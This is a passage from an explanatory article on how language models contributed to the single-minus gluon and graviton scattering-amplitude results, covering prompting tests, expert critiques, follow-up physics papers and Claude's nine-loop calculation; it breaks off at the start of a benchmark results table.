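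−Σ over splits of D × (jump in z̃) = Σ over gluons of ω (z̃ − m)²

In the example, the splits contribute −1 and 15, and the right-hand side is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The right-hand side is positive unless all the z̃'s are equal, so at least one split must contribute a positive amount, and its switch is off.

Guevara and colleagues mention "a weighted-variance identity" but do not write it down, so a reader has to reconstruct it. Some of Krys's trouble therefore comes from how briefly they wrote up the proof. But his low odds are for finding the proof, and thinking of the identity is harder than checking it.

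Krys inferred from the wording of OpenAI's February post that the internal model's 12-hour run was very independent, perhaps with a few nudges. The post doesn't mention nudges. He also wondered whether the "scaffolded" system was one model, or several attempts running in parallel with another model choosing the best.

### Why the graviton paper impressed him more

Krys found that the physicists' messages in the graviton transcript were short, and he calls them "nudges to keep going". He had expected to see them correcting mistakes, explaining concepts and suggesting theorems. They had "essentially dumped the first paper into the model" and asked for the gravity version, which he found "very, very impressive". He explains that gravity is notoriously hard to work with, and that even if the outline of a proof carries over, each step needs different theorems and checks. He thinks top researchers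 would have needed at least weeks of concentrated effort, perhaps months.

Krys is right that the messages are short, but he underrates their content. One gave the model the gravity recursion, and another suggested looking for an ordering of the z̃'s, which directed it toward the decay region.

The recursion matters most here because it removes much of what makes gravity so hard. It joins only two groups of gravitons at a time, so the model didn't need to use the more complicated vertices of Einstein's full theory. The model still had to account for gravitons having no fixed order, and it did that well, but the problem was much smaller than "redo this for gravity" suggests.

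Guevara and colleagues seem to have expected less trouble than Krys did. In February, they wrote that their construction "generalizes directly from gluon to graviton amplitudes". They may have already tried this with GPT-5.2 Pro, so the statement may not be purely a prediction. OpenAI's March post is closer to Krys's estimate, though both are guesses.

Krys also concludes from the paper's speed that AI must have done most of the work. He counts 15 days from the start of the published chat to the paper, in a field where people often release no more than three papers a year. The work began earlier, since OpenAI had announced the graviton extension four days before that chat. But a few weeks is still fast, and the transcript supports his conclusion for the main derivation.

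Krys overstates the case when he writes that Guevara and colleagues admit AI generated the core ideas. In the paper, they say only that the two models played "a significant role at all stages".

### Could another model have found the loophole?

The loophole was the one part Krys credited entirely to people, so he tested whether a model could find it. He used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because he had no access to GPT-5.2 Pro, and he turned web search off so the model could not look up the gluon paper. He tried three prompts, running each three or four times, and read the summaries of the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

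All three prompts began by describing the power-counting argument for why single-minus amplitudes vanish.

| What the prompt added | What Opus 4.6 did |
|---|---|
| A question about whether the argument always holds | Pointed out that the amplitudes are nonzero once diagrams have loops, and recalled more elegant proofs |
| A statement that someone had recently found a flaw | Thought for much longer and tried many ideas, but missed the loophole |
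| A statement that the argument fails in a specific kinematic regime, and a request for that regime and its spacetime signature | Found the half-collinear regime in every run |

Krys says the answers hardly varied between runs. He was impressed by the range of ideas the model tried after the second prompt, and thought it did better than he would have in a day or more. The smaller model Sonnet 4.6 also found the loophole. Krys estimated that, given the third prompt, he would have had less than a 50% chance of finding it himself, even during his doctorate.

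The third prompt revealed more of the answer than its wording suggests. It was a request for the signature as a pair of numbers, with ordinary spacetime, (1,3), as an example. In four dimensions, if we ignore which kind of direction comes first, the only other options are (0,4) and (2,2). With (0,4), every direction is spatial, so a massless particle's momentum, if real, must be zero. That leaves (2,2), which is Klein signature.

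Most of the rest follows from known facts. The two kinds of bracket are independent in Klein signature, and physicists already knew that the three-particle single-minus amplitude is nonzero where the angle brackets vanish. The model still had to connect this to the polarization vectors in the argument. Comparing the model with Krys on this step sets a low standard, since he admits that he wasn't familiar with Klein signature.

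The three-particle case also makes the first result look worse for the model. Krys had asked whether there were any exceptions, and this is a well-known one. But he saw no sign that the model considered unusual momenta, so it seems to have missed this exception as well as the new one.

The failures are weak evidence because there were so few runs. A model that found the loophole one time in five would miss it in all four runs about 41% of the time. The test can rule out that Opus 4.6 usually finds the loophole from the vaguer prompts, but not that it sometimes does. Krys also changed several things between the second and third prompts, so we can't tell whether mentioning a kinematic regime would have been enough without the question about signature.

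Krys couldn't share the chats because he used a work account that doesn't allow sharing outside his organization, so readers have to trust his judgment that the model's reasoning matched the paper's. But he published the prompts, so anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

A bigger problem is that Krys's test doesn't measure the ability to choose a question. Even his vaguest prompt told the model which argument to doubt, while the physicists had to pick that argument out of everything in the textbooks. They may have had a clue that Krys didn't give the model. Guevara and colleagues raise a puzzle about self-dual gravity's classical solutions, which is a good reason to doubt that the amplitudes are zero.

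A better test would give a model the puzzle without naming the argument, or give it a list of standard arguments, only a few of which have loopholes, and see which ones it challenges. The list would need sound arguments because a model that finds a "flaw" in everything would eventually find this flaw too.

So the experiment shows that, in early 2026, a model could find this loophole when someone told it roughly where to look. Lupsasca had a similar experience, and said that models could answer sharp questions but not yet work out which ones to ask. Krys agrees that people were still better at choosing the questions, though he doubts this will last. He isn't sure how companies would train a model to have research intuition, since there is little clean data for it.

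### Where he and von Hippel disagree

Both men graded the gluon paper, and their verdicts are closer than their tone.

| | Von Hippel on 4gravitons | Krys |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Most students could do it, perhaps after a couple of weeks | Doctoral-level work |
| Conjecture | Easy, given the short formulas | Impressive as part of the whole; no separate grade |
| Proof | Mostly not very difficult, but with an unusual opening idea | Beyond him without guidance |
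| Disclosure | Inappropriate for a paper that showcases a technology | Misses the records, but doesn't criticize the authors for it |

Krys and von Hippel agree that the simplification takes more than pressing a button in Mathematica and that a doctoral student could do it. Von Hippel considers that level of work ordinary because he compares the model with the students who do such projects every year. Krys compares it with the language models of five years earlier, which could barely do modular arithmetic, and finds the progress astonishing. Both reactions are reasonable, but neither is much evidence of whether the formula matters to physics.

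Von Hippel and Krys disagree about how hard the proof is, partly because they have different conditions in mind. Von Hippel thinks an unusually bright student could contribute about as much as the internal model over several months, and such a student would have supervisors to ask. Krys asks whether he could have found the proof with no guidance. Von Hippel also had a longer research career and recognized the time-ordered methods from other amplitude papers, whereas Krys specialized in collider calculations. Von Hippel is therefore probably the better judge of how hard the proof is for an expert, and Krys of how hard it is for someone who has recently finished a doctorate.

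Von Hippel and Krys both assessed the result without seeing the prompts. Von Hippel concluded that without them he couldn't say whether the result revealed anything new about the technology. Krys guessed at the missing details, mostly in the model's favour. He marked these as guesses, but his overall verdict depends on them. A reader of his essay suggested a checklist of what authors should share when they want a paper to count as evidence about a model. Much of the disagreement would probably disappear if the gluon prompts and replies were available.

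### Is the model just a calculator?

Krys expected people to say that the AI had only simplified an expression, like a more sophisticated calculator, and he calls this a straw man. Someone using algebra software has to decide which identities to apply, in what order, and how to group and factor the terms. A bad choice leads back to the starting point or to something useless, as when a school pupil spends a page proving that 0 = 0.

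Krys is right that the simplification took judgment, but the objection is stronger than he allows, because Lupsasca conceded that ordinary software could in principle simplify the amplitudes one by one. Without a comparison with such software, we don't know how much the language model added at this stage.

Krys also answers critics who think it is cheating for a model to use software tools. He points out that people rely on tools too, and that Leonardo da Vinci could not have done the physics that undergraduates do now, though his brain was much like theirs. This is a good reply, but he adds that the models matched people without using such tools, which is probably wrong. According to Lupsasca, GPT-5.2 Pro reported that it had written a program and checked thousands of possibilities.

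Krys answers critics, including a YouTuber who argued that people had made the discovery while AI automated the laborious part. Krys replies that the AI found a new region of momenta, and that the YouTuber missed this because it is in the paper and not in OpenAI's post. The region is in the paper, but Guevara and colleagues don't say there that a model found it.

The graviton transcript gives Krys a stronger example. In the chat that OpenAI released, the user asked whether any further conditions would simplify the sum, and the model replied with the one-outlier condition and a proof that it worked. A calculator works only on the expression its user enters, under conditions the user has chosen.

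## How amplitude specialists judged and used the physics

Von Hippel and Krys mainly evaluated the model. Other specialists argued about how new the physics was, and some built on it.

Vasily Sotnikov, who works on amplitudes, discussed the gluon paper's novelty in a comment under von Hippel's post about it. He accepted that the closed formula was new and should interest people in the field. But he objected to the message around it, "starting from the title itself", that everyone had believed these amplitudes vanish until the authors found otherwise. He thought people who work with helicity amplitudes should hardly be surprised that these can be nonzero when momenta are complex, since three-particle amplitudes exist for essentially the same reason. He quoted a LinkedIn post in which one of the authors wrote that people had assumed for decades that these amplitudes were zero, and he hoped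 attentive referees would catch the problem.

Von Hippel replied on 4gravitons that someone who thought it through could have guessed there was a loophole, but he suspected few people had. He recalled that some referees of his own paper on cube roots in amplitudes told him the result was to be expected, yet he and his co-authors kept meeting people at conferences who were convinced it was impossible. He argued that a result is worth a paper if most colleagues don't expect it.

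Witten's 2003 remark comes close to giving the half-collinear condition. It refers to twistor space, where each particle's coordinates include its λ, so every angle bracket vanishes if all the particles sit at one point. An expert could have worked out from it where to look 22 years earlier.

But specialists also continued to rely on the tree amplitudes being zero. Miller explains that some theorists hoped to describe self-dual gravity by a theory on the boundary of spacetime. Because the tree amplitudes were zero, such a description had no scattering to reproduce until they included loops. In 2022 Ponomarev studied a theory with massless particles of spin greater than 2 and computed quantities that its symmetry suggested should be its amplitudes. These were built from delta functions and nonzero only for collinear momenta, but the theory's actual amplitudes were supposed to vanish. Mattia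 Serrani and Evgeny Skvortsov of the University of Mons write in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* that nobody knew how to reconcile these results with the vanishing amplitudes until the gluon paper appeared.

That seems to settle, in von Hippel's favour, whether the result deserved a paper. Sotnikov has the stronger case on presentation, because the LinkedIn post he quoted makes a qualification about special momenta sound like the correction of a decades-old mistake. Guevara and colleagues are more careful in the text of the gluon paper than in its title. They say that for generic momenta, including complex ones, two minus-helicity gluons are still the fewest possible.

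### How close it is to the three-particle case

That last statement is also a problem for Sotnikov's explanation, because complex momenta alone are not enough. Von Hippel noticed this and ended his reply by asking how directly the new case is linked to the three-particle one, and whether the special collinear limit is necessary. Nobody answered him under the post, but the later papers contain most of an answer.

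In a suitable frame, the three-gluon amplitude is [12] times a delta function that enforces conservation of momentum. With only three particles, that delta function forces the angle brackets to vanish, and one can rewrite it as delta functions of the angle brackets times a factor of 1/|[12]|. Multiplying this factor by [12] gives the sign of [12], the first amplitude listed in the gluon paper. Brandhuber and colleagues do the same rewriting in a supersymmetric theory and, like Miller, see the new amplitudes as an extension of the three-particle one.

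The full amplitude for n particles contains n + 1 delta functions, of which n − 1 set angle brackets to zero and two make the λ̃'s add up to zero. Conservation of momentum accounts for four, which is all of them for three particles but leaves n − 3 to explain for any larger number. A tree diagram in which lines always meet in threes has exactly n − 3 internal lines, so each internal line would have to supply one delta function.

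We can therefore use the analogy with three particles to decide where to look, as Sotnikov said, but it doesn't show that we will find anything there. To find out, we need to know how an internal line behaves when its squared momentum is zero.

### The part that textbooks drop

An internal line carrying squared momentum s contributes 1/(s + iε). Separating the real and imaginary parts gives

1/(s + iε) = s/(s² + ε²) − iε/(s² + ε²)

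As ε shrinks, the first term becomes 1/s everywhere except at s = 0, where it treats the two sides symmetrically. Mathematicians call this the principal value and write it PV(1/s). The second term is a bump around s = 0 that grows taller and narrower, and the area under ε/(s² + ε²) is π however small ε is. In the limit,

1/(s + iε) = PV(1/s) − iπ δ(s)

Brandhuber and colleagues use this split to separate the rational part of an amplitude, which is zero in the single-minus case, from the distributional part that remains. Their paper first appeared on 27 March 2026. In the 21 September revision, they write that one of the lessons is that the amplitudes follow from the ordinary Feynman rules, but standard modern methods need refining to capture them.

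Four gluons are enough to see both halves at work. Let gluons 1, 2 and 3 have plus helicity and gluon 4 minus, and scale each λ to the form (1, z), so that ⟨ij⟩ = zᵢ − zⱼ. Two diagrams respect the colour order. In one, gluons 1 and 2 join first, and in the other, gluons 2 and 3 do. Apart from common factors, their sum is

[12] [1+2, 3] / ( ⟨12⟩[12] + iε ) + [23] [1, 2+3] / ( ⟨23⟩[23] + iε )

If we ignore the iε, this equals

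( ⟨12⟩[12] + ⟨13⟩[13] + ⟨23⟩[23] ) / ( ⟨12⟩⟨23⟩ )

The numerator is the squared total momentum of the three plus-helicity gluons. Momentum conservation makes this equal to the squared momentum of gluon 4, which is zero because gluon 4 is massless.

If the four particles have z values of 0, 1, 3 and 2, with [12] = 1, [13] = 1 and [23] = −2, the two diagrams contribute 1 and −1, which add up to zero. For gravitons, the brackets in the numerators are squared and there are three diagrams, because any pair can join first. At the same momenta, the three diagrams contribute −1, 4 and −3, which also add up to zero.

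Now take the delta function in the first gluon diagram. It can be rewritten using

δ( ⟨12⟩[12] ) = δ(⟨12⟩) / |[12]|

so the [12] in the numerator turns into its sign. Once ⟨12⟩ = 0, conservation of momentum requires

⟨13⟩ λ̃₃ + ⟨14⟩ λ̃₄ = 0

If λ̃₃ and λ̃₄ point in different directions, the only solution is ⟨13⟩ = ⟨14⟩ = 0, so all four λ's are proportional. This answers von Hippel's second question for four particles, since one vanishing angle bracket forces the others to vanish. Guevara and colleagues state that the conclusion extends by induction to any number of gluons.

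Solving those two equations also produces a factor 1/|[34]|. The other bracket in the numerator, [1+2, 3], equals [34] because the λ̃'s add up to zero, so together they leave only the sign, sg[34]. The first diagram therefore gives sg[12] · sg[34], and the second likewise gives sg[23] · sg[41]. The papers define their delta functions to have area 2π instead of 1, which turns the π into ½. The result is the gluon paper's four-particle formula.

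The same steps give absolute values instead of signs in the graviton paper, because the numerator there contains [12]² instead of [12], and [12]²/|[12]| is |[12]|. The three diagrams give the three products in the four-graviton formula.

### What BCFW recursion misses

Amplitude specialists rarely add up Feynman diagrams any more, which may be one reason the delta functions went unnoticed. A common alternative is BCFW recursion, which shifts the momenta of two particles in proportion to a complex number w while keeping every particle massless and the total momentum unchanged. The amplitude becomes a function of w, with a pole wherever an internal line's squared momentum reaches zero. The amplitude splits into two smaller ones at each pole. Physicists then use a theorem of complex analysis to recover the original amplitude from its poles.

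This works for the rational part of an amplitude. A delta function is not a rational function of w and has no poles to add up, so the method doesn't capture it.

For four particles with one minus, the recursion would have to join two three-particle amplitudes that have one minus leg each. Each of these needs all its λ's to be proportional. The shift changes only one particle's λ, so the two external particles on the other side of the internal line from it would already need proportional λ's. At generic momenta their λ's aren't proportional, so the recursion returns zero, with no hint that anything is missing.

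### How much depends on the iε

Serrani and Skvortsov point out a further dependence. The iε rule is Feynman's choice for how to treat an internal line at s = 0, and it isn't the only one. They write the general choice as

PV(1/s) − iπ α δ(s)

where α may depend on the momentum. Feynman's rule sets α to 1. The retarded and advanced rules, which describe waves travelling only forwards or only backwards in time, set it to plus or minus the sign of the energy. In the four-gluon amplitude each term is multiplied by the α of its internal line.

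So with α = 0, the plain principal value, the four-gluon amplitude is zero everywhere. The comparison with three particles is weakest here, because the three-gluon amplitude has no internal lines and so doesn't change.

The objection has limits, since Feynman's rule is the standard one and nobody picked it to get this answer. In ordinary spacetime, the rule means that positive energies travel forwards in time, though its meaning is less obvious with two time directions. Guevara and colleagues use Feynman's rule throughout the gluon paper, but mention that others have considered different rules in Klein signature.

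### Supersymmetric versions

The gluon paper said that the construction "has a simple supersymmetrization", which its authors would report elsewhere. Six weeks later, Brandhuber and colleagues published their own supersymmetrization. They report that Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the calculations under their supervision.

They work in N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a more symmetric version of the theory of gluons that specialists often use to test ideas. Each particle can be in one of 16 states: a gluon of either helicity, one of eight fermion states, or one of six states with no spin. A superamplitude combines the amplitudes for all these states into one expression, using four bookkeeping variables, written η, for each particle. A particle with no η's is a plus gluon, and each η lowers its helicity by ½, so a particle with all four is a minus gluon.

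Their formula for n particles has the form

i^(2−n) × Δ × Ã × δ²( Σ ⟨ri⟩ λ̃ᵢ ) × δ⁴( Σ ⟨ri⟩ ηᵢ )

Here Δ sets all the angle brackets to zero, r is a reference spinor that drops out of the answer, and Ã is the gluon paper's stripped amplitude, rewritten so that it no longer depends on the frame. The last factor supplies exactly four η's. If all four belong to particle 1, the formula reproduces the amplitude with one minus gluon. If two particles have two each, it describes two spinless particles and n − 2 plus gluons. The stripped amplitude is the same in every case, so any simplification found for gluons also applies to the other particles. Brandhuber and colleagues also show that this is the only N=4 completion of the gluon result.

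They then prove that the superamplitude has dual superconformal symmetry, which other tree amplitudes in this theory share. The momenta add up to zero, so laid end to end they form a closed polygon with corners x₁, x₂, … xₙ. The main part of this symmetry concerns inversion, which replaces each corner x by x/x². According to the proof, inversion changes the superamplitude only by the factor x₁² x₂² ⋯ xₙ².

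Most of the proof is counting powers of the xᵢ². The factor Δ, with its denominators, contributes (x₁²)² x₂² ⋯ xₙ², the delta function for the λ̃'s contributes (x₁²)³, and the one for the η's contributes (x₁²)⁻⁴. The exponents of x₁² add up to 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, as required. It remains to show that Ã doesn't change.

Ã is built from the signs of brackets between neighbouring blocks of gluons. In the polygon, two neighbouring blocks span three corners A, B and C, and inversion divides their bracket by x_A² x_B² x_C². If every x² is positive, no sign flips. In Klein signature x² may be negative, and then the two terms of the four-gluon amplitude can pick up different signs, so inversion symmetry fails. Brandhuber and colleagues avoid this by moving the origin far enough away to make every x² positive, since Ã doesn't depend on where the origin is. They connect the difficulty to the iε, because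 an inversion with mixed signs would reverse the iε of some internal lines. This is harmless for ordinary amplitudes but matters for these.

The proof covers all half-collinear momenta, so it doesn't use the product formula that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured. It uses the colour order because only an ordered list of particles has neighbouring blocks. The paper doesn't claim the symmetry for gravitons.

Another standard method has the same limitation as BCFW. Many N=4 tree amplitudes can be computed by integrating over a Grassmannian, a space whose points are planes of some fixed dimension. In the single-minus case the planes are lines, and Brandhuber and colleagues did the integral exactly. It gives every factor of the superamplitude except Ã, which holds all the interesting dependence on the momenta. They suspect that choosing the real region of integration more carefully would supply Ã, but they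 don't work this out.

They also leave open what replaces Ã when the momenta are complex. The signs in Ã come from absolute values that appear only when the delta functions are real. The gluon authors' belief that the amplitudes also exist for complex momenta therefore remains about as unsettled as before.

For gravity, Brandhuber and colleagues write the corresponding superamplitude in N=8 supergravity, with eight η's per particle and absolute values in place of signs. They find that general requirements, such as treating all gravitons alike, fix the three- and four-graviton stripped amplitudes up to an overall factor. In hindsight, one could nearly have guessed the four-graviton formula without recursion. For five or more gravitons, they take the stripped amplitude from the graviton paper, so their work extends that paper but doesn't check its harder cases.

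### Gravitons from gluons

In April, Serrani and Skvortsov provided a more useful check by showing that the tree amplitudes of every self-dual theory, including gravity, reduce to those of self-dual Yang–Mills.

They start from a known way of organizing gluon amplitudes. Fix the first and last gluons and let the rest appear in every possible order between them. For each order, multiply the stripped amplitude by a chain of the constants that describe how colour charges combine. Then add up the orders. Serrani and Skvortsov replace the colour constants with those of a different algebra, which describes the theory's interactions in terms of momenta. For gravity each link in the chain becomes a square bracket. The order 1, 2, …, n gets the weight

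[12] × [1+2, 3] × … × [1+…+(n−2), n−1]

The four gravitons from the worked example make a good test, since the gluon amplitudes at those momenta are already known. The order 1234 has gluon amplitude 1 and weight [12] × [1+2, 3] = (−1) × (−9) = 9. The order 1324 is 1423 read backwards, so its gluon amplitude is −1, and its weight is [13] × [1+3, 2] = (−5) × 3 = −15. The sum is

1 × 9 + (−1) × (−15) = 24

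This agrees with both formulas in the graviton paper. The calculation is different because the gluon amplitudes are whole numbers that change only in jumps, and all the smooth dependence on momentum comes from the brackets.

The method covers all half-collinear momenta and any number of gravitons, but it doesn't shorten anything by itself. For ten gravitons, it requires a sum over 40,320 orders, while the product formula in the decay region has eight factors.

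Serrani and Skvortsov's construction also bears on a question that Brandhuber and colleagues raise. Physicists can usually build a gravity amplitude from two copies of a gauge-theory amplitude, a relation known as the double copy. An absolute value is a number times its own sign, which looks like a hint of two copies, but Brandhuber and colleagues couldn't identify them. Serrani and Skvortsov describe their construction as a different kind of double copy, which combines the gluon amplitude with an algebra that need not define a theory on its own.

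They were mainly interested in theories with higher spins. An argument going back to Weinberg implies that massless particles with spin above 2 scatter trivially in flat space, which they call the main obstacle to using such theories there. Half-collinear amplitudes avoid this obstacle. For the largest of these theories, chiral higher-spin gravity, they sum over all helicities and find that each ordered contribution matches Ponomarev's 2022 expression except for an extra factor, the stripped gluon amplitude. That factor depends on the iε rule, and they have not yet found a rule that makes the two agree completely. They hope the match will help complete a proposed duality between this theory and a simpler one on the boundary of flat spacetime.

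### A check from curved spacetime

Serrani and Skvortsov also suggest looking for consequences in anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime that theorists study because its physics can be described on its boundary. The boundary quantities have a pole where the particles' total energy goes to zero, and the coefficient of that pole is the flat-space amplitude for the same process.

In August, *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* did this calculation for four gluons. For generic boundary momenta, the coefficient of the single-minus pole vanishes, consistent with the textbook result. When all the angle brackets vanish, the coefficient becomes singular, and adding an iε turns the singularity into the gluon paper's four-particle amplitude. The agreement is reassuring and shows that the answer survives a change of spacetime. But the iε goes in by hand here too, and the agreement doesn't show whether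 another rule would be equally good.

### Self-dual gravity, with and without the exception

The graviton paper makes its strongest physical claim about self-dual gravity. The puzzle was how nearly trivial tree amplitudes could encode the theory's rich classical solutions. Guevara and colleagues answer that the amplitudes "are in fact nonzero for any number of gravitons".

Miller's August notes on the same theory have a different emphasis. Miller states in the abstract that only the one-loop amplitudes with all plus helicities are nontrivial, and a chart in the introduction lists the single-minus tree amplitudes as zero except for three particles. Miller corrects this in a footnote, saying that the amplitudes "are not identically zero but are instead distributional". Much later, after proving that the single-minus trees vanish, Miller discusses the loophole in one paragraph.

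Miller knows the new work well and is writing a paper with Guevara and Elizabeth Himwich on loops in these theories. So Miller probably judged that, for most purposes, a newcomer to the subject needs the result that these amplitudes are zero.

The notes also weaken the puzzle the graviton paper sets out to solve. The classical solutions of self-dual gravity can be built from currents, which are amplitudes with one leg off-shell, and these are nonzero even at generic momenta. For two gravitons the current is proportional to [12]/⟨12⟩, and for more gravitons it is a sum over trees with one such ratio for each line. The currents can therefore account for the richness of the solutions whether or not the amplitudes vanish. The new amplitudes may still carry the same information in a more physical form, but someone would have to reconstruct a solution from them to show it.

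Specialists disagree about whether these amplitudes belong to the self-dual theory. Brandhuber and colleagues call the single-minus configuration the first one outside the self-dual sector, while Miller and the graviton paper place it inside. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. A strictly self-dual field contains only plus-helicity waves, but the theory called self-dual gravity also allows a minus-helicity wave to travel across such a field. Miller remarks that the name is customary rather than exact.

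It is harder to tell whether the result affects loop amplitudes. Miller shows that the one-loop all-plus amplitudes are simple ratios of brackets by cutting the loop into two trees. Depending on the cut, either both trees are single-minus or one is all-plus. Single-minus and all-plus trees are zero at generic momenta, which rules out logarithms and other complicated functions. If single-minus trees are nonzero at special momenta, they might affect the loop amplitudes in Klein signature. Brandhuber and colleagues say that whether they do is a natural first question for anyone looking for a physical use of the result.

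### The record after nine months

Specialists took up the gluon paper quickly. Brandhuber and colleagues, Serrani and Skvortsov, and Miller all cited it, and none of them co-wrote either OpenAI paper. But Skvortsov thanks Skinner and Strominger, two of the OpenAI papers' authors, for discussions, and Miller collaborates with Guevara, another author. Only the paper by Brandhuber and colleagues shows no such connection, so it is the best evidence of outside interest.

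The graviton paper has had less influence of its own. It is the basis of one short section near the end of the supersymmetry paper. Serrani and Skvortsov cite it but derive their gravity results from the gluon amplitudes. The four-gluon calculation in anti-de Sitter space involves no gravitons. Brandhuber and colleagues do say that the gravitational side "deserves further attention", and they list a closed form for larger numbers of gravitons among the next steps.

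The September revision by Brandhuber and colleagues still cites the gluon paper only by its preprint number, although it gives journal references for most older work. Serrani and Skvortsov do the same in a reference list that includes a journal article from September 2026. This suggests that no journal had published the gluon paper by then, or that neither group had noticed. Peer review matters less here than for most papers, because other groups have now derived the simplest amplitudes by several routes, which is a more thorough check than referees usually make. Sotnikov's complaint still needs a referee's judgment because it was about framing, which rederiving the amplitudes cannot settle.

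These specialists mostly used the fact that the amplitudes are nonzero and the general structure of the stripped amplitude. They made little use of the short product formulas, the part OpenAI advertised. The symmetry proof works without them, the higher-spin results take the stripped gluon amplitude as given, whatever its form, and the curved-space check stops at four particles. So for gluons, the follow-up work rests mainly on what the physicists had found before they used the models.

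Von Hippel had asked whether the result would make anything people want to calculate easier, and so far it hasn't. Brandhuber and colleagues state that amplitudes confined to such a thin set of momenta don't contribute to the probabilities that experiments measure. They point instead to twistor theory and the study of gravity through its boundary, where theorists already work in Klein signature and delta functions of this kind are common. For them, the two papers removed a false assumption and opened several tractable problems. That is a respectable result for two short papers, though the graviton paper contributed less to it.

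## What later work showed about models as collaborators

In March, outsiders had only one transcript to judge from, and it covered a problem that suited the model well. Physicists have since tried newer models on harder problems, the first of which came from the same field.

### Von Hippel's challenge

On 7 August von Hippel, who had compared the gluon work to a student project, challenged AI companies to solve one of the big outstanding problems in amplitudes. He wrote on 4gravitons that he would "really start to worry" when AI did so. One of his examples was the six-particle amplitude in N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory at nine loops. The idea came largely from Anastasia Volovich, one of the theorists to whom Anthropic had traced the half-collinear regime. In a June talk she had called the nine-loop calculation a benchmark for any "AI takeover".

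Loops make amplitudes more precise and much harder to calculate. In a tree diagram, conservation of momentum fixes the momentum of every internal line. Any amount of momentum can circulate around a closed loop, so physicists must integrate over every possibility. Each loop adds four integrals, so a single nine-loop diagram has 36, and the number of diagrams also grows quickly. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, according to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. The amplitudes in the gluon and graviton papers have no loops, though the formulas cover any number of particles.

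Specialists have gone furthest in the planar version of the N=4 theory, which keeps only diagrams that can be drawn without crossing lines. Dixon's group went from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. Von Hippel co-authored the papers that reached five, six and seven loops, as 新智元 points out in *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026). Researchers reached eight using antipodal duality, which Dixon and Li (2026) describe in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* as a relation between the six-gluon amplitude and a different quantity with three particles.

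Researchers obtained all of these high-loop results with a method called the bootstrap, which *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) explains, rather than by evaluating every integral directly. They work out or guess which types of function can appear in the answer, then use symmetries and known limits to determine how much of each the answer contains.

As a toy example, suppose an answer must have the form ax² + bxy + cy². If it stays the same when x and y swap, then c = a. If it also vanishes when x = y, then b = −2a. One known value, say 3 at x = 1 and y = 0, gives a = 3, so the answer is 3(x − y)², found without doing an integral. The nine-loop calculation uses the same method with an enormous number of unknowns.

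Von Hippel chose the problem because he thought the obstacle was limited computing power rather than a lack of ideas. He asked for a solution that used only the computing resources an academic could afford.

### What Claude did, and what it cost

At the end of August two physicists at Anthropic told von Hippel that Claude had finished the calculation. 张 reports that they used Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, through the company's Claude Science platform. They described the problem in one sentence and then asked only for a progress report every few hours. Over several days, Claude carried out the bootstrap by two independent routes. The two answers agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients, and Dixon then verified the result himself. 新智元 quotes Dixon as saying that most theorists around him had long accepted that language models would upend physics but did not know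 when it would happen to them, and that for him the day was 1 September.

Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000, and the whole project cost a few thousand dollars. Von Hippel's figure of "$1,000 or so" is closer to the cost of one route than to the total.

Claude's nine-loop calculation was longer than the graviton derivation, but it needed fewer new ideas and much less steering. For the graviton derivation, people sent 15 messages and supplied the gravity recursion. But Claude also had more to work from. Von Hippel says its problem came with "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers". GPT-5.2 Pro could follow the gluon paper for only part of the derivation, and had to find a new condition before the amplitude would simplify.

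The result also wasn't quite the test von Hippel had wanted. He had expected the calculation to be unaffordable without a new technique, but nobody needed one. He estimated that at least 90% of the computing cost went on running Claude, so on a bill of $1,000 the mathematics itself cost $100 or less. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with far less help from AI, so the calculation was evidently within reach of people who knew the method and had time to carry it out.

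Von Hippel thinks the episode shows little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spend can now do. He doubts that anyone could have done the same six months earlier, shortly after the graviton paper. If he is right, his modest grade for the gluon work in March is consistent with his respect for the September result, because the models had improved in between.

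Anthropic paid von Hippel to write about this in a guest post on its website, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), published on 25 September. In it, he recalls wanting to see a model do something he knew from experience to be hard. He explained on his own blog that he had asked for the fee because he is a freelancer, that it was about what journalism would have paid him, and that he signed nothing and allowed only light edits. He had not seen the model's logs, so the claim that one sentence was enough rests on Anthropic's word, although other physicists can try the same thing with a public model. Dixon checked the amplitude itself.

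### Asking the experts first

For the gluon paper, Lupsasca brought OpenAI's models to physicists who already had the problem, and those physicists became authors. Anthropic's physicists solved the nine-loop problem before contacting Dixon. Von Hippel had expected them to approach an academic first. He says that had been the usual pattern, and gives the March publicity as an example. He felt "more than a little blindsided", and lucky that Dixon didn't seem angry with him for posting the challenge.

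These were different companies in different positions, so the contrast doesn't show that either changed its behaviour. OpenAI could hardly have left out Strominger, Skinner and Guevara, because the long gluon expressions were in their unpublished work. The nine-loop problem and the method for solving it had already been published. Companies will have less practical need to involve specialists as models get better at following published methods.

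Von Hippel told Anthropic to contact one of the scientists involved before attempting any other problem on his list. This was partly a matter of politeness, but he also wanted to make sure the company understood the problem and had a plan for verifying the answer. The nine-loop amplitude was particularly easy to verify, but other results may not be. In the graviton transcript, the model's first formula passed both checks in the prompt and was still wrong. Asking first might also reveal that someone else is already close to a solution, as another group was here.

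### Fifty unpublished calculations

One complaint on Hacker News in March was that a company can try many problems and publicize a rare success. In October, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured newer models' success rates on 50 problems that physicists had chosen in advance.

They asked specialists for problems related to current research, with answers that were easy to verify, hard to guess and not publicly available. Some contributors gave unpublished results from their notes. More often they took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed it so that the published answer no longer helped. A world expert could typically solve one of the problems in about a day or less without AI.

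One problem is to find the Page time of a black hole, the moment when the entropy of its radiation stops growing, in a particular four-dimensional setup. A published paper treats the five-dimensional case. Adapting it to four dimensions requires rederiving the equations and solving them numerically, with care at the endpoints where they become singular. This took Suvrat Raju, a co-author of the original paper and one of the organizers of the test, about a day.

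Each model got the problem without hints and ran as an agent that could write and run programs. On one track it could also search the web. When an answer was a formula, the organizers asked for its value at given numbers so that they could mark it automatically. They ran each model once on each track.

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without | Average cost with web search |
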